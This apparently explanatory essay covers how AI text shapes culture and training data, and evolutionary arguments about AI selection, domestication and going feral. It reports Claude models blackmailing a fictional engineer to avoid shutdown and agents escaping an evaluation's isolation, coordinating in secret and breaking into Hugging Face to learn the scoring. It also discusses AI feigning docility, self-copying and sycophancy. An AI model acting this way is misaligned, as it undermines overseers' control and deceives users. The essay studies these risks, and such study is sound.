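Culture now also passes from models to people. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web by late 2024, although people had written about 86 percent of those that ranked in Google's search results. Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked the sudden spread of words that chatbots use often, such as "delves", through millions of biomedical abstracts. They estimated that at least 13.5 percent of abstracts from 2024 were written or edited with a language model. This estimate is more reliable than Graphite's because it does not depend on software to identify individual texts as AI-written.

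Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes, and found that speakers also began to say "delve" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. Some may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, but the change also appeared in some kinds of conversational podcast.

A loss of variety would matter more than new vocabulary, which is fairly harmless. Farrell and colleagues note that large models tend to be more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

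Much of the text that language models write ends up in the training data of later models, which led to fears of "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

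The cause is a process that biologists know as genetic drift. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions quail. If a model writes 1,000 new sentences in the same proportions, the chance that none of them mentions quail is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

When each generation of models learns from the output of the last, rare facts disappear first and errors accumulate. Once facts about quail, for example, have dropped out of the training data, later generations have no way to learn them.

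This kind of collapse requires each generation's text to replace everything before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when new text is added to the old text instead. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after *n* generations *n* times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its first-generation size, however many generations follow. Developers have kept their older human text, and they filter and grade much of the AI text they use. Leading models have improved greatly while AI text has spread, so general collapse now looks unlikely, though a slow loss of rare knowledge and unusual styles would be harder to notice.

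### Predictions that enter the training data

The early predictions are part of human culture. *Erewhon* and Eliot's chapter are out of copyright and freely available online, so they are almost certainly in the training data of today's models, along with a century of films and novels about murderous robots. If models learn from such texts how an AI behaves, a prediction could help bring about what it describes.

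In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four small language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in what they learned about AI. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added millions of articles and stories, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Six models from five developers wrote the added documents, which is a case of horizontal transmission. The four models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations.

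| Training text | Bad choices in situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI did make these models choose worse, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. After the usual later training in helpfulness and safety, the model trained on good examples still did best, making bad choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a model with a clear idea of bad behavior is easier to train out of it. In a summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues add that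 further training on harmless material moved the models back toward their earlier rates.

It is much easier to influence how a model chooses between two written options than how it behaves in real work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The documents affected the model's answers to questions closely related to them, but made no consistent difference when it worked as an agent. On several tests, the version trained on stories of bad AI behaved better than the version trained on stories of good AI. OpenAI left out safety training, and using more documents might have had a larger effect.

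The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* objects that some experiments add the harmful documents late in training, which gives them more influence than they would have among trillions of other words, and that simple further training removes most of the effect. Tice and colleagues avoided the timing problem by adding documents from the start, but their models were small.

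In the best-known real case, from Anthropic's tests in 2025, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's researchers blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of an AI acting on its own. It argues that Claude treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test Claude behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which supports this account.

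Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, all written by AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that stories can improve a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that other stories had caused the problem.

A little later training can override what a model learns from such documents. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional trading company whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules even when that costs money. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the rules and profit favored the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the rules 90 percent of the time. In another run, 2 percent of the training decisions favored profit over the rules, and the model then followed the rules only 13 percent of the time. When asked, it still described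 the rules correctly and said it preferred them to profit.

On this evidence, stories about AI probably affect a model's behavior mainly in situations that its later training did not cover. The loop also means that the early writers deserve less credit for their predictions. Butler thought that machines would come to rule through something like natural selection. If a model resists being switched off because it is imitating a story about a machine that did so, it fulfills the story's prediction, but not for the reason the author gave.

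## Who decides which AI systems are copied?

Butler expected machines to gain power through selection rather than imitation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the fullest modern version of that argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Whether the argument holds depends largely on who chooses which systems are copied.

### Why selection might favor selfish machines

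Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will build many different systems. Each generation resembles the last because it inherits weights, data or designs from earlier models. Finally, people adopt and imitate some systems more than others.

The traits that spread are the ones that get a system adopted. Being useful helps, but so does only seeming useful. A system that a business cannot easily switch off will outlast one it could easily do without. Hendrycks also imagines companies that tell their agents not to get caught breaking the law, rather than not to break it. Those agents have more options, so they generally do better, and other companies copy them.

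Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, such as their weights or design, at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A lion that kills another male's cubs knows nothing about genes, but he leaves more offspring because lionesses without cubs mate sooner. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks often counts a system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, which would also make the power loom selfish. The alarming cases are systems that deceive people, resist being switched off or gather power.

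The argument has two premises: natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and competition may make natural selection the dominant force in AI development. For example, a company might check its AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and stop checking to save money. Its rivals would then have to do the same or fall behind.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence. Engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way. Developers repeatedly gave up some understanding for better performance. This shows that they select for performance when they have to choose, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish.

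### Dogs, cats and degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that these are only minimum conditions, which very different processes can satisfy. They borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, variation comes from small random changes, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans the outcome.

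AI models differ greatly from those cases, mainly because people decide which versions to keep. The models' lines of descent are also tangled. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they can redesign a model completely instead of altering it in small steps.

| | Wild animals | Dogs and sheep | Today's AI models | AI that had gone feral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of variation | Random mutation and mating | Random mutation and planned mating | Changes that developers choose | Copying errors, or changes the systems make |
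| Who controls reproduction | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, and anyone who downloads open weights | The systems themselves |
| What spreads | Whatever leaves most offspring | What breeders want | What developers, customers and regulators want | Whatever copies itself and avoids deletion |

Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between breeding and natural selection because Lewontin's conditions cover both, and Boudry and Friederich agree that they do. But the rule that selection favors selfishness is based on wild animals, and it fails for many domesticated ones. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient, which is nearly the opposite of selfish. This selection met Lewontin's conditions, since the dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of offspring.

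The usual test of domestication is whether humans control a population's reproduction. House cats pass it only partly, since most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population goes feral when humans lose that control, as they had with the cats on Butler's sheep runs. By this test, today's AI models are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and produced offspring.

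One could still call a cocker spaniel's genes selfish, because they give it floppy ears that lead people to breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich accept this description but say it adds nothing to the simpler explanation that people like floppy ears.

They also warn that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and such dogs sometimes attack their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would control their reproduction completely, but the weapons would still be dangerous. If people know that a system is domesticated, they know whom to hold responsible for its traits, but not whether those traits are good.

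### Could a clever system feign docility?

An AI system might work out what its developers are looking for, which a dog cannot do with its breeder. If the system wanted to survive, it could behave well until its developers had copied it widely. Boudry and Friederich grant that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication.

They answer that such a system is already selfish, so its pretense cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could be the source only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never selected against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

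That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but much of the danger remains. A model might acquire a drive to survive from something other than selection, such as stories about machines that fight for their lives. Developers who judge models by their behavior could then keep a dangerous one because it looked harmless. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe even without natural selection.

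### Breeding for wool and breeding for intelligence

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, where parasites evolved without anyone choosing them, was a small and safely enclosed ecosystem.

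These terms correspond closely to domestication and going feral. The two sides disagree about how long breeders can stay in control. Farmers bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that selecting for intelligence may therefore weaken the breeders' control.

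Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs improved only at chess, and skill at chess gives them no way to influence the people who run them. Border collies are a better example for his side, since shepherds bred them both to learn quickly and to obey. Even the cleverest collie, though, is much less intelligent than a shepherd. Nobody has bred an animal to human intelligence, so the history of farming can't settle the dispute.

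Boudry also published a shorter version of his case, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), in PNAS. He argues that people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on tests that people chose.

Müller and colleagues answered in July that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Even a model that passes *n* independent tests without failing could have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures, even if the tests perfectly represented real use.

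In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. This is true, but misjudging a puppy left a breeder with one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may give it to millions of people on the same day.

Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive systems could gain influence over people and use it to reproduce more successfully. Boudry disagrees and thinks that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copying does not depend on whether the deception works. That is probably right for a single conversation. But companies also train later models on users' ratings, so a misleading answer that pleases a user can shape the next model, even if no model wants anything.

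### What if some systems went feral?

Both sides think feral AI would be dangerous and hard to eradicate. Any imperfect attempt to delete it would favor the copies best at escaping, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 can hide, and each purge deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. After two purges, far fewer copies would remain, but 71 percent of them could hide.

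Boudry expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, not the end of the world. He notes that parasites rarely kill off their hosts and that obedient AI systems could hunt the feral ones. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so feral AI might start out fairly docile. These points are reasonable, but a parasitic fungus that people carried around the world has driven dozens of frog species extinct, and feral AI could do a great deal of damage without killing everyone.

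Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves as a sign that the danger is close. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should prevent grave or irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Boudry answers that caution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from pollution, because people burned fossil fuels instead. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less in practice than the tone of their exchange suggests.

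An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence for each side. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents escaped their enclosure, which is what Müller and his co-authors fear. But escaped animals go feral only if they then breed on their own, and these agents are not known to have reproduced on their own.

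### When does a system become a lineage?

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell when one is turning into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose assessing an AI system together with the software around it for five properties, each of which is present in some system today.

| Property | Where it exists today |
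|---|---|
| The system can copy itself or start new instances | Laboratory tests of self-copying |
| Changes persist and pass to later versions | Adapted open-weight models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of agents |
| Something produces variation | Further training, merged models and agents that rewrite their own code |
| Some variants do better than others | Test scores, user ratings and sales |
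| The system can act on its surroundings | Agents that use web browsers, command lines and cloud computers |

No publicly known system combines all five for long without people to run it. Regulators could therefore use the list as an early warning, by watching for systems that combine items on it instead of waiting for one to escape.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent that cover instructions, memories and tools as well as weights. Before release, developers would have to show that an agent cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also have to sign each variant so they could identify and revoke it later. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but don't say how much variation or persistence would be too much. Revoking a variant works only while someone controls all its copies, and no one does for open-weight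 models.

### How many breeders are there?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and perhaps a dozen companies worldwide train models that come close. The cost of computing power keeps most others out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems built since 2019. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019. The data cover only a fraction of the world's AI computers, but the imbalance is so large that better data would probably not reverse it.

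Open-weight models let many more people decide what to copy. The best ones are Chinese. In testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The estimate covers Chinese models in general, but it is a reasonable guide to how far open-weight models lag because most of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a model seven months behind would handle tasks only about a quarter as long as those a frontier model can handle.

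Many users accept that disadvantage. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of the main open-weight language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since automated programs may fetch the same model repeatedly, while a large company may download it once and serve millions of customers. About three quarters of the downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are much less capable than the leading ones.

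Research papers provide a second measure. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44 percent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen.

American companies have adopted Chinese models too, and some politicians are alarmed. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began an investigation by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* notes that Airbnb had reportedly chosen Qwen over American models because it was cheaper and faster.

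*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record, describes a report the chairmen published on 20 November 2026. The report found that startups and large companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairmen consider this trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. The chairmen have political reasons to stress the danger, but their admission that the models work well is credible because it doesn't help their case.

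### Many variants, few ancestors

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors argue that domestication is the wrong comparison for open-weight models. Copying and changing them takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things, so the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds had no central breeding program either. Thousands of farmers each kept the plants and animals they liked. He argues that such varied aims make the whole population less likely to develop in one direction, including toward selfishness.

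The number of breeders has grown. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. By 2025, more than half of downloads were of models from developers outside the top 20. Many developers now compress or adapt other people's models and pass them on, forming a new layer of breeders between the original companies and the users.

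But many of these breeders start from the same stock. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base of 69 percent of new adaptations of the language models they tracked in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. Meta's Llama had fallen from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. Economists measure such concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares *s*:

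H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If *k* families had equal shares, *H* would be 1/*k*, so 1/*H* gives the effective number of families. Qwen and Llama together contribute 0.69² + 0.11², or about 0.49, to *H*, and the remaining 20 percent can add at most 0.04. New adaptations that month were therefore about as concentrated as if two families had split them equally.

Alibaba released a new version of Qwen in February, so that month may have been unusual, although Qwen's share had been at least 40 percent since the previous May. The population also changes quickly, as Llama's decline shows. Even so, open weights have produced many variants from few ancestors. Developers who release open weights can no longer recall a bad model, and users are less independent of one another than the number of variants suggests.

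### One mistake, copied everywhere

When a few companies control which AI systems are copied, they can select deliberately by testing a model, refusing to release it or correcting its successor. But their bad decisions also affect everyone who uses their models. Hendrycks notes that farmers plant different varieties so that one disease doesn't destroy a whole field, and that identical AI systems would likewise share their weaknesses.

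In 1970, a fungus destroyed roughly 15 percent of the American corn crop. About 85 percent of the country's corn carried an inherited trait that made it vulnerable to the fungus. Seed companies had spread the trait because it saved them from removing the plants' tassels by hand. Breeders were still in control of the corn, and they had chosen the trait deliberately and for a sensible reason.

Suppose that five hospitals each rely on one AI system, and that each model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that a certain event would trigger. If all five systems descend from the same model and inherit its flaws, the chance that the event makes them all fail is 10 percent. If they come from five independent models, it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The average number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, but with independent models, patients could usually go to another hospital.

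Models from different companies are less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same text and from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on a widely used set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Five hospitals using five different suppliers would therefore be safer than five sharing one supplier, but much less safe than the calculation suggests.

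Central control makes a known mistake easier to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering to its users. The fault spread quickly through a service that hundreds of millions of people used, but the company withdrew the update within days.

Müller and his co-authors want central human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be the best protection against systems that might escape, but it would protect less well against a flaw that the controllers share or fail to notice. Regulators could partly guard against both by requiring control over self-copying while encouraging companies to develop models independently, although training several truly separate lineages would be expensive.

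### Does competition make selection blind again?

Companies choose their models deliberately, but competition also selects among companies and their products. No one plans the result of that competition, so selection at this higher level might be blind.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems undergo natural selection even when people choose which ones to copy, because the people formally in control often have to choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they prefer. Improving an AI to beat a rival's is easy to interpret as natural selection, and on this interpretation "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A company that selects its systems for honesty achieves little if customers prefer a rival's more ruthless systems.

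Boudry and Friederich answer that the results of competition depend on what customers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than either industry because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference should favor selfishness in particular.

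The comparison with airlines is only partly valid. Everyone can see a plane crash, and the airline usually loses money because of it. If an AI system slightly misleads a million people, none of them may notice, and the company may even profit. Aviation and nuclear power also owe much of their safety to regulators, so their histories are better evidence that competition can be compatible with safety than that it produces safety.

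What Darwin called "unconscious selection" fits this case better than either blind selection or planned breeding. When people keep the animals they like best, the breed changes even though they don't intend to change it. Similarly, each AI customer has a reason for choosing a model, but none of them chooses what models in general will become. Boudry is right that human motives are still responsible, as they are when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. But an outcome that no one intended can be as harmful as one that blind selection produced.

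The distinction affects the remedy because companies and governments, unlike viruses, can agree on rules. There are also too few leading AI companies, and they fail too rarely, for selection among them to shape them quickly. Competition works mostly through managers who imitate their rivals, and managers can respond to laws. Competition therefore restores some of the blindness of natural selection, but people could still remove much of it if they managed to agree.

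### Verdicts

Butler described people breeding machines for profit, which was already partly true because Victorian manufacturers built whichever engines sold. In *Erewhon*, his fictional author adds that animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines cannot struggle and "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who stops improving machines, he writes, falls behind in the competition and may even die. This anticipated the core of Hendrycks's argument by 151 years.

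The prediction is *partly borne out*. People still breed the machines, mostly for profit, and they keep going partly because they fear rivals. But this pressure can be resisted. In June 2026 the US government had two leading models withdrawn, though only for a few weeks. The final step Butler predicted, in which this breeding leaves machines in charge, has not happened.

Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favor selfish AI is *not borne out so far*. He was writing mainly about future systems and set no deadline. It would gain support if a lineage of AI systems became steadily more deceptive or harder to switch off over several generations, despite its developers' efforts to prevent this.

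## Does human selection produce machines that serve people?

In his 1863 letter, Butler argued that machines would "treat us kindly" even if they came to rule us, because their existence would depend on ours as ours depends on the lower animals. He reworked the passage in *Erewhon*, where the machines also "rule us with a rod of iron". The treatise against machines in that book introduces the argument with the words "Herein lies our danger" and attributes it to complacent opponents, who point out how well people treat domestic animals and have no doubt that people's meat-eating has made the animals happier.

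The joke shows the weak point in the argument. Ranchers depend on cattle for a living but still slaughter them. An owner who depends on a herd has a reason to keep it going but can still treat every animal in it badly. Butler's conclusion follows only if machines that treat people well do better than machines that depend on people just as much but treat them badly.

### Kindness as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's sentence and look for such an advantage. In their mathematical model, lineages of AI systems compete to leave copies. Each system either spends some of its resources on serving people, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned", or spends everything on copying itself, which they call "self-directed". Each lineage passes on one trait, the share of its systems that serve people.

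In normal times, helping people puts an AI lineage at a disadvantage. Healthier and richer people can support more AI, but they can support every lineage, including those that did nothing for them, so this indirect benefit gives the helpful lineage no edge over its rivals.

Helpful systems get their advantage from disasters. Systems in one lineage share weights and data centers, so a single flaw, power failure or shutdown order can stop all of them at once, and people then have to restart them. If people restart the helpful systems first, a lineage that helps people has somewhat fewer copies in good times but survives a failure. This can happen without any system foreseeing the failure or wanting anything.

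An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Good and bad periods are equally likely. A helpful system leaves one copy in either kind of period. A self-directed system leaves three in a good period and none in a bad one, because nobody restores it. If a share *f* of a lineage's systems help, the lineage multiplies by *f* + 3(1 − *f*), or 3 − 2*f*, in a good period and by *f* in a bad one. Over one period of each kind, it multiplies by

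*f* × (3 − 2*f*)

This is zero when *f* is 0 or 1.5, and it peaks halfway between them, at 0.75.

| Share of systems that help | Growth in a good period | Growth in a bad period | Growth over one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 3 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 75% | × 1.5 | × 0.75 | × 1.125 |
| 100% | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

A self-directed system leaves 1.5 copies on average and a helpful one leaves only 1, but a lineage of only self-directed systems dies out in the first bad period. The lineage in which three quarters of systems help grows by about 6 percent per period and eventually outnumbers all the others.

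Serious failures are presumably much rarer than this. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, and let *c* be the share of its copies that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Finally, let *k* be a lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, Lo and Zhao show that the share of helpful action that selection favors is

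*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1)

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. In the invented example, *p* is 1/2, *c* is 2/3, *s* is 1 and *k* is 0, which gives 0.75. With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping, the answer is only 0.2, even if people never restore the wrong system.

### When the advantage disappears

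The second term of the formula accounts for people's mistakes. If people in the invented example restore the right systems only 80 percent of the time, the best share of helpful action falls from 75 to 58 percent. At 62.5 percent accuracy or below, the best share is zero, because selfish systems are rescued nearly as often without helping. People have to judge much more accurately when failures are rare. With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent loss from helping, they need to be right more than about 86 percent of the time for selection to favor any help.

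The third term covers machines that can restore themselves. With the same two figures, selection stops favoring machines that help people once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, however accurately people judge. If self-repair takes resources away from helping people, the change is abrupt. As soon as self-repair gives more protection for the same resources, selection favors lineages that put everything into self-repair and nothing into helping people. Butler saw this danger when he allowed that machines might one day reproduce without human help.

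AI systems can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. If the number of systems grows a thousandfold while the number of engineers stays the same, each system gets, on average, a thousandth of the help after a failure. Each system then gains little by helping people in return. Lo and Zhao find that if the systems can keep multiplying without people, this decline in help per system eventually ends helpful behavior permanently.

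People may also leave it to others to check which systems are helpful, because checking takes time and money but everyone benefits from the result. In the model, some people check and others restore systems at random. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and disappear, and helpful AI disappears with them. If the checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only when enough people already do it. In *Erewhon*, Butler describes people who would not bother to check. The treatise predicts that most of humanity will accept any arrangement that brings "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate".

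This part of the model is the least realistic, because checking passes from parents to children and takes many generations to spread or die out, while real people can take up a habit in a week. But the underlying problem does exist outside the model, and it can appear within a single generation. Few people who buy milk test it for bacteria. They rely on inspectors paid through taxes, and a similar arrangement could work for AI.

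One of Lo and Zhao's results supports a modest version of Butler's claim. In their model, AI systems cannot drive humanity to extinction if they cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population falls, so does its ability to repair AI, and each failure destroys more of the systems causing the harm. The population then recovers. This protects humanity as a whole, as ranching protects cattle, but not any individual person.

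Selection can also favor systems that help people, but not enough for people to thrive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself. In 2.4 percent of the combinations, the amount of help that selection favored met people's needs. When people also rewarded helpful systems in normal times, with a bonus worth 20 percent of a system's usual output of copies, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. Nobody knows the true ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that rewarding helpful systems all the time works much better than rescuing them after a disaster.

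### Does the insurance model fit today's AI?

Customers already reward help all the time by paying for it. When the reward is larger than the cost of helping, selection in the model favors full help even without a disaster. The insurance therefore matters mainly for help that no customer wants to buy, such as an unwelcome truth or protection for a stranger the customer wants to cheat.

Two recent events resemble the failures in the model. After the US government's order of June 2026 shut down two Anthropic models, officials let them return once the company had agreed to further safeguards, so their restoration depended on something close to good behavior. By contrast, when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it restored a system that its users liked. An AI lineage that depends on users' judgment does best by being likable, which is not the same as being good for them.

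Lo and Zhao also assume that systems in the same lineage act independently, so some can help while others copy themselves. If they all act the same way at once, the lineage can no longer hedge. Selection then favors either full help or none, and full help becomes harder to sustain. Independence is not a safe assumption, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated despite their supposed isolation.

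### When AI systems design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, a system's descendants resemble it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) asks what happens when each program designs a successor that may be nothing like it. In his model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. But people do not control what successor a program designs.

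Harris begins with a famous result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose that type *i* makes up a share *xᵢ* of a population and has fitness *fᵢ*, meaning that each individual leaves *fᵢ* offspring exactly like itself. The mean fitness *F* is the sum of all the *xᵢfᵢ*. After one generation, type *i* has a share of *xᵢfᵢ*/*F*, so the new mean is

new *F* = (sum of *xᵢfᵢ*²) / *F*

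The variance *V* is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the sum in the brackets equals *F*² + *V*. Therefore

new *F* = *F* + *V*/*F*

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can never fall. If three types with fitness 1, 2 and 3 start in equal shares, the mean is 2 and the variance is 2/3, so the mean rises by 1/3, to 2.33. A direct count gives the same result. Three individuals, one of each type, leave six offspring: one with fitness 1, two with fitness 2 and three with fitness 3. Their total fitness is 14, and 14/6 is 2.33. The mean keeps rising toward 3 and stops there, when no variation remains.

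This proof assumes that offspring have the same fitness as their parents. If they don't, the equation needs another term:

new *F* = *F* + *V*/*F* + average change from parent to offspring

Random mutation usually makes this last term negative, because most mutations are harmful. If nearly every mutation ruins the descendants of the fittest type, a less fit type that tolerates mutation can outlast it. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

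For programs that design their successors, the last term could take any value. If the three types in the example all designed successors half as fit as themselves, mean fitness would fall from 2 to 1.17, even though selection worked as before. In Harris's simplest case, each program designs just one successor, so people have nothing to choose between and fitness can fall toward zero.

A capable program may design something worse than itself. Harris agrees that this example is counterintuitive, but a decline can be a step toward later success, as it was for the programs in Avida that evolved EQU through a harmful mutation. In the long run, a program's success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but its successors all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its successors all have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has three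 descendants and B has one. After three generations, A still has three and B has four. A developer who picks the best current model may therefore end up with a less successful line of descendants.

Harris proves that fitness will rise to the highest level the programs can reach if two further assumptions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve what the lineage has achieved, so a bad design can no longer destroy it.

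The first assumption is reasonable, because computing power is finite. The second is easy to meet in part, since a company can keep a model's weights on a disk. But a locked copy also has to keep its fitness, and demand for real models falls when better ones appear. Few customers in 2026 would pay for the computing power to run the best model of 2023. The guarantee also implies that nearly all the programs are locked copies in the long run, so fitness reaches its maximum only as self-design ends.

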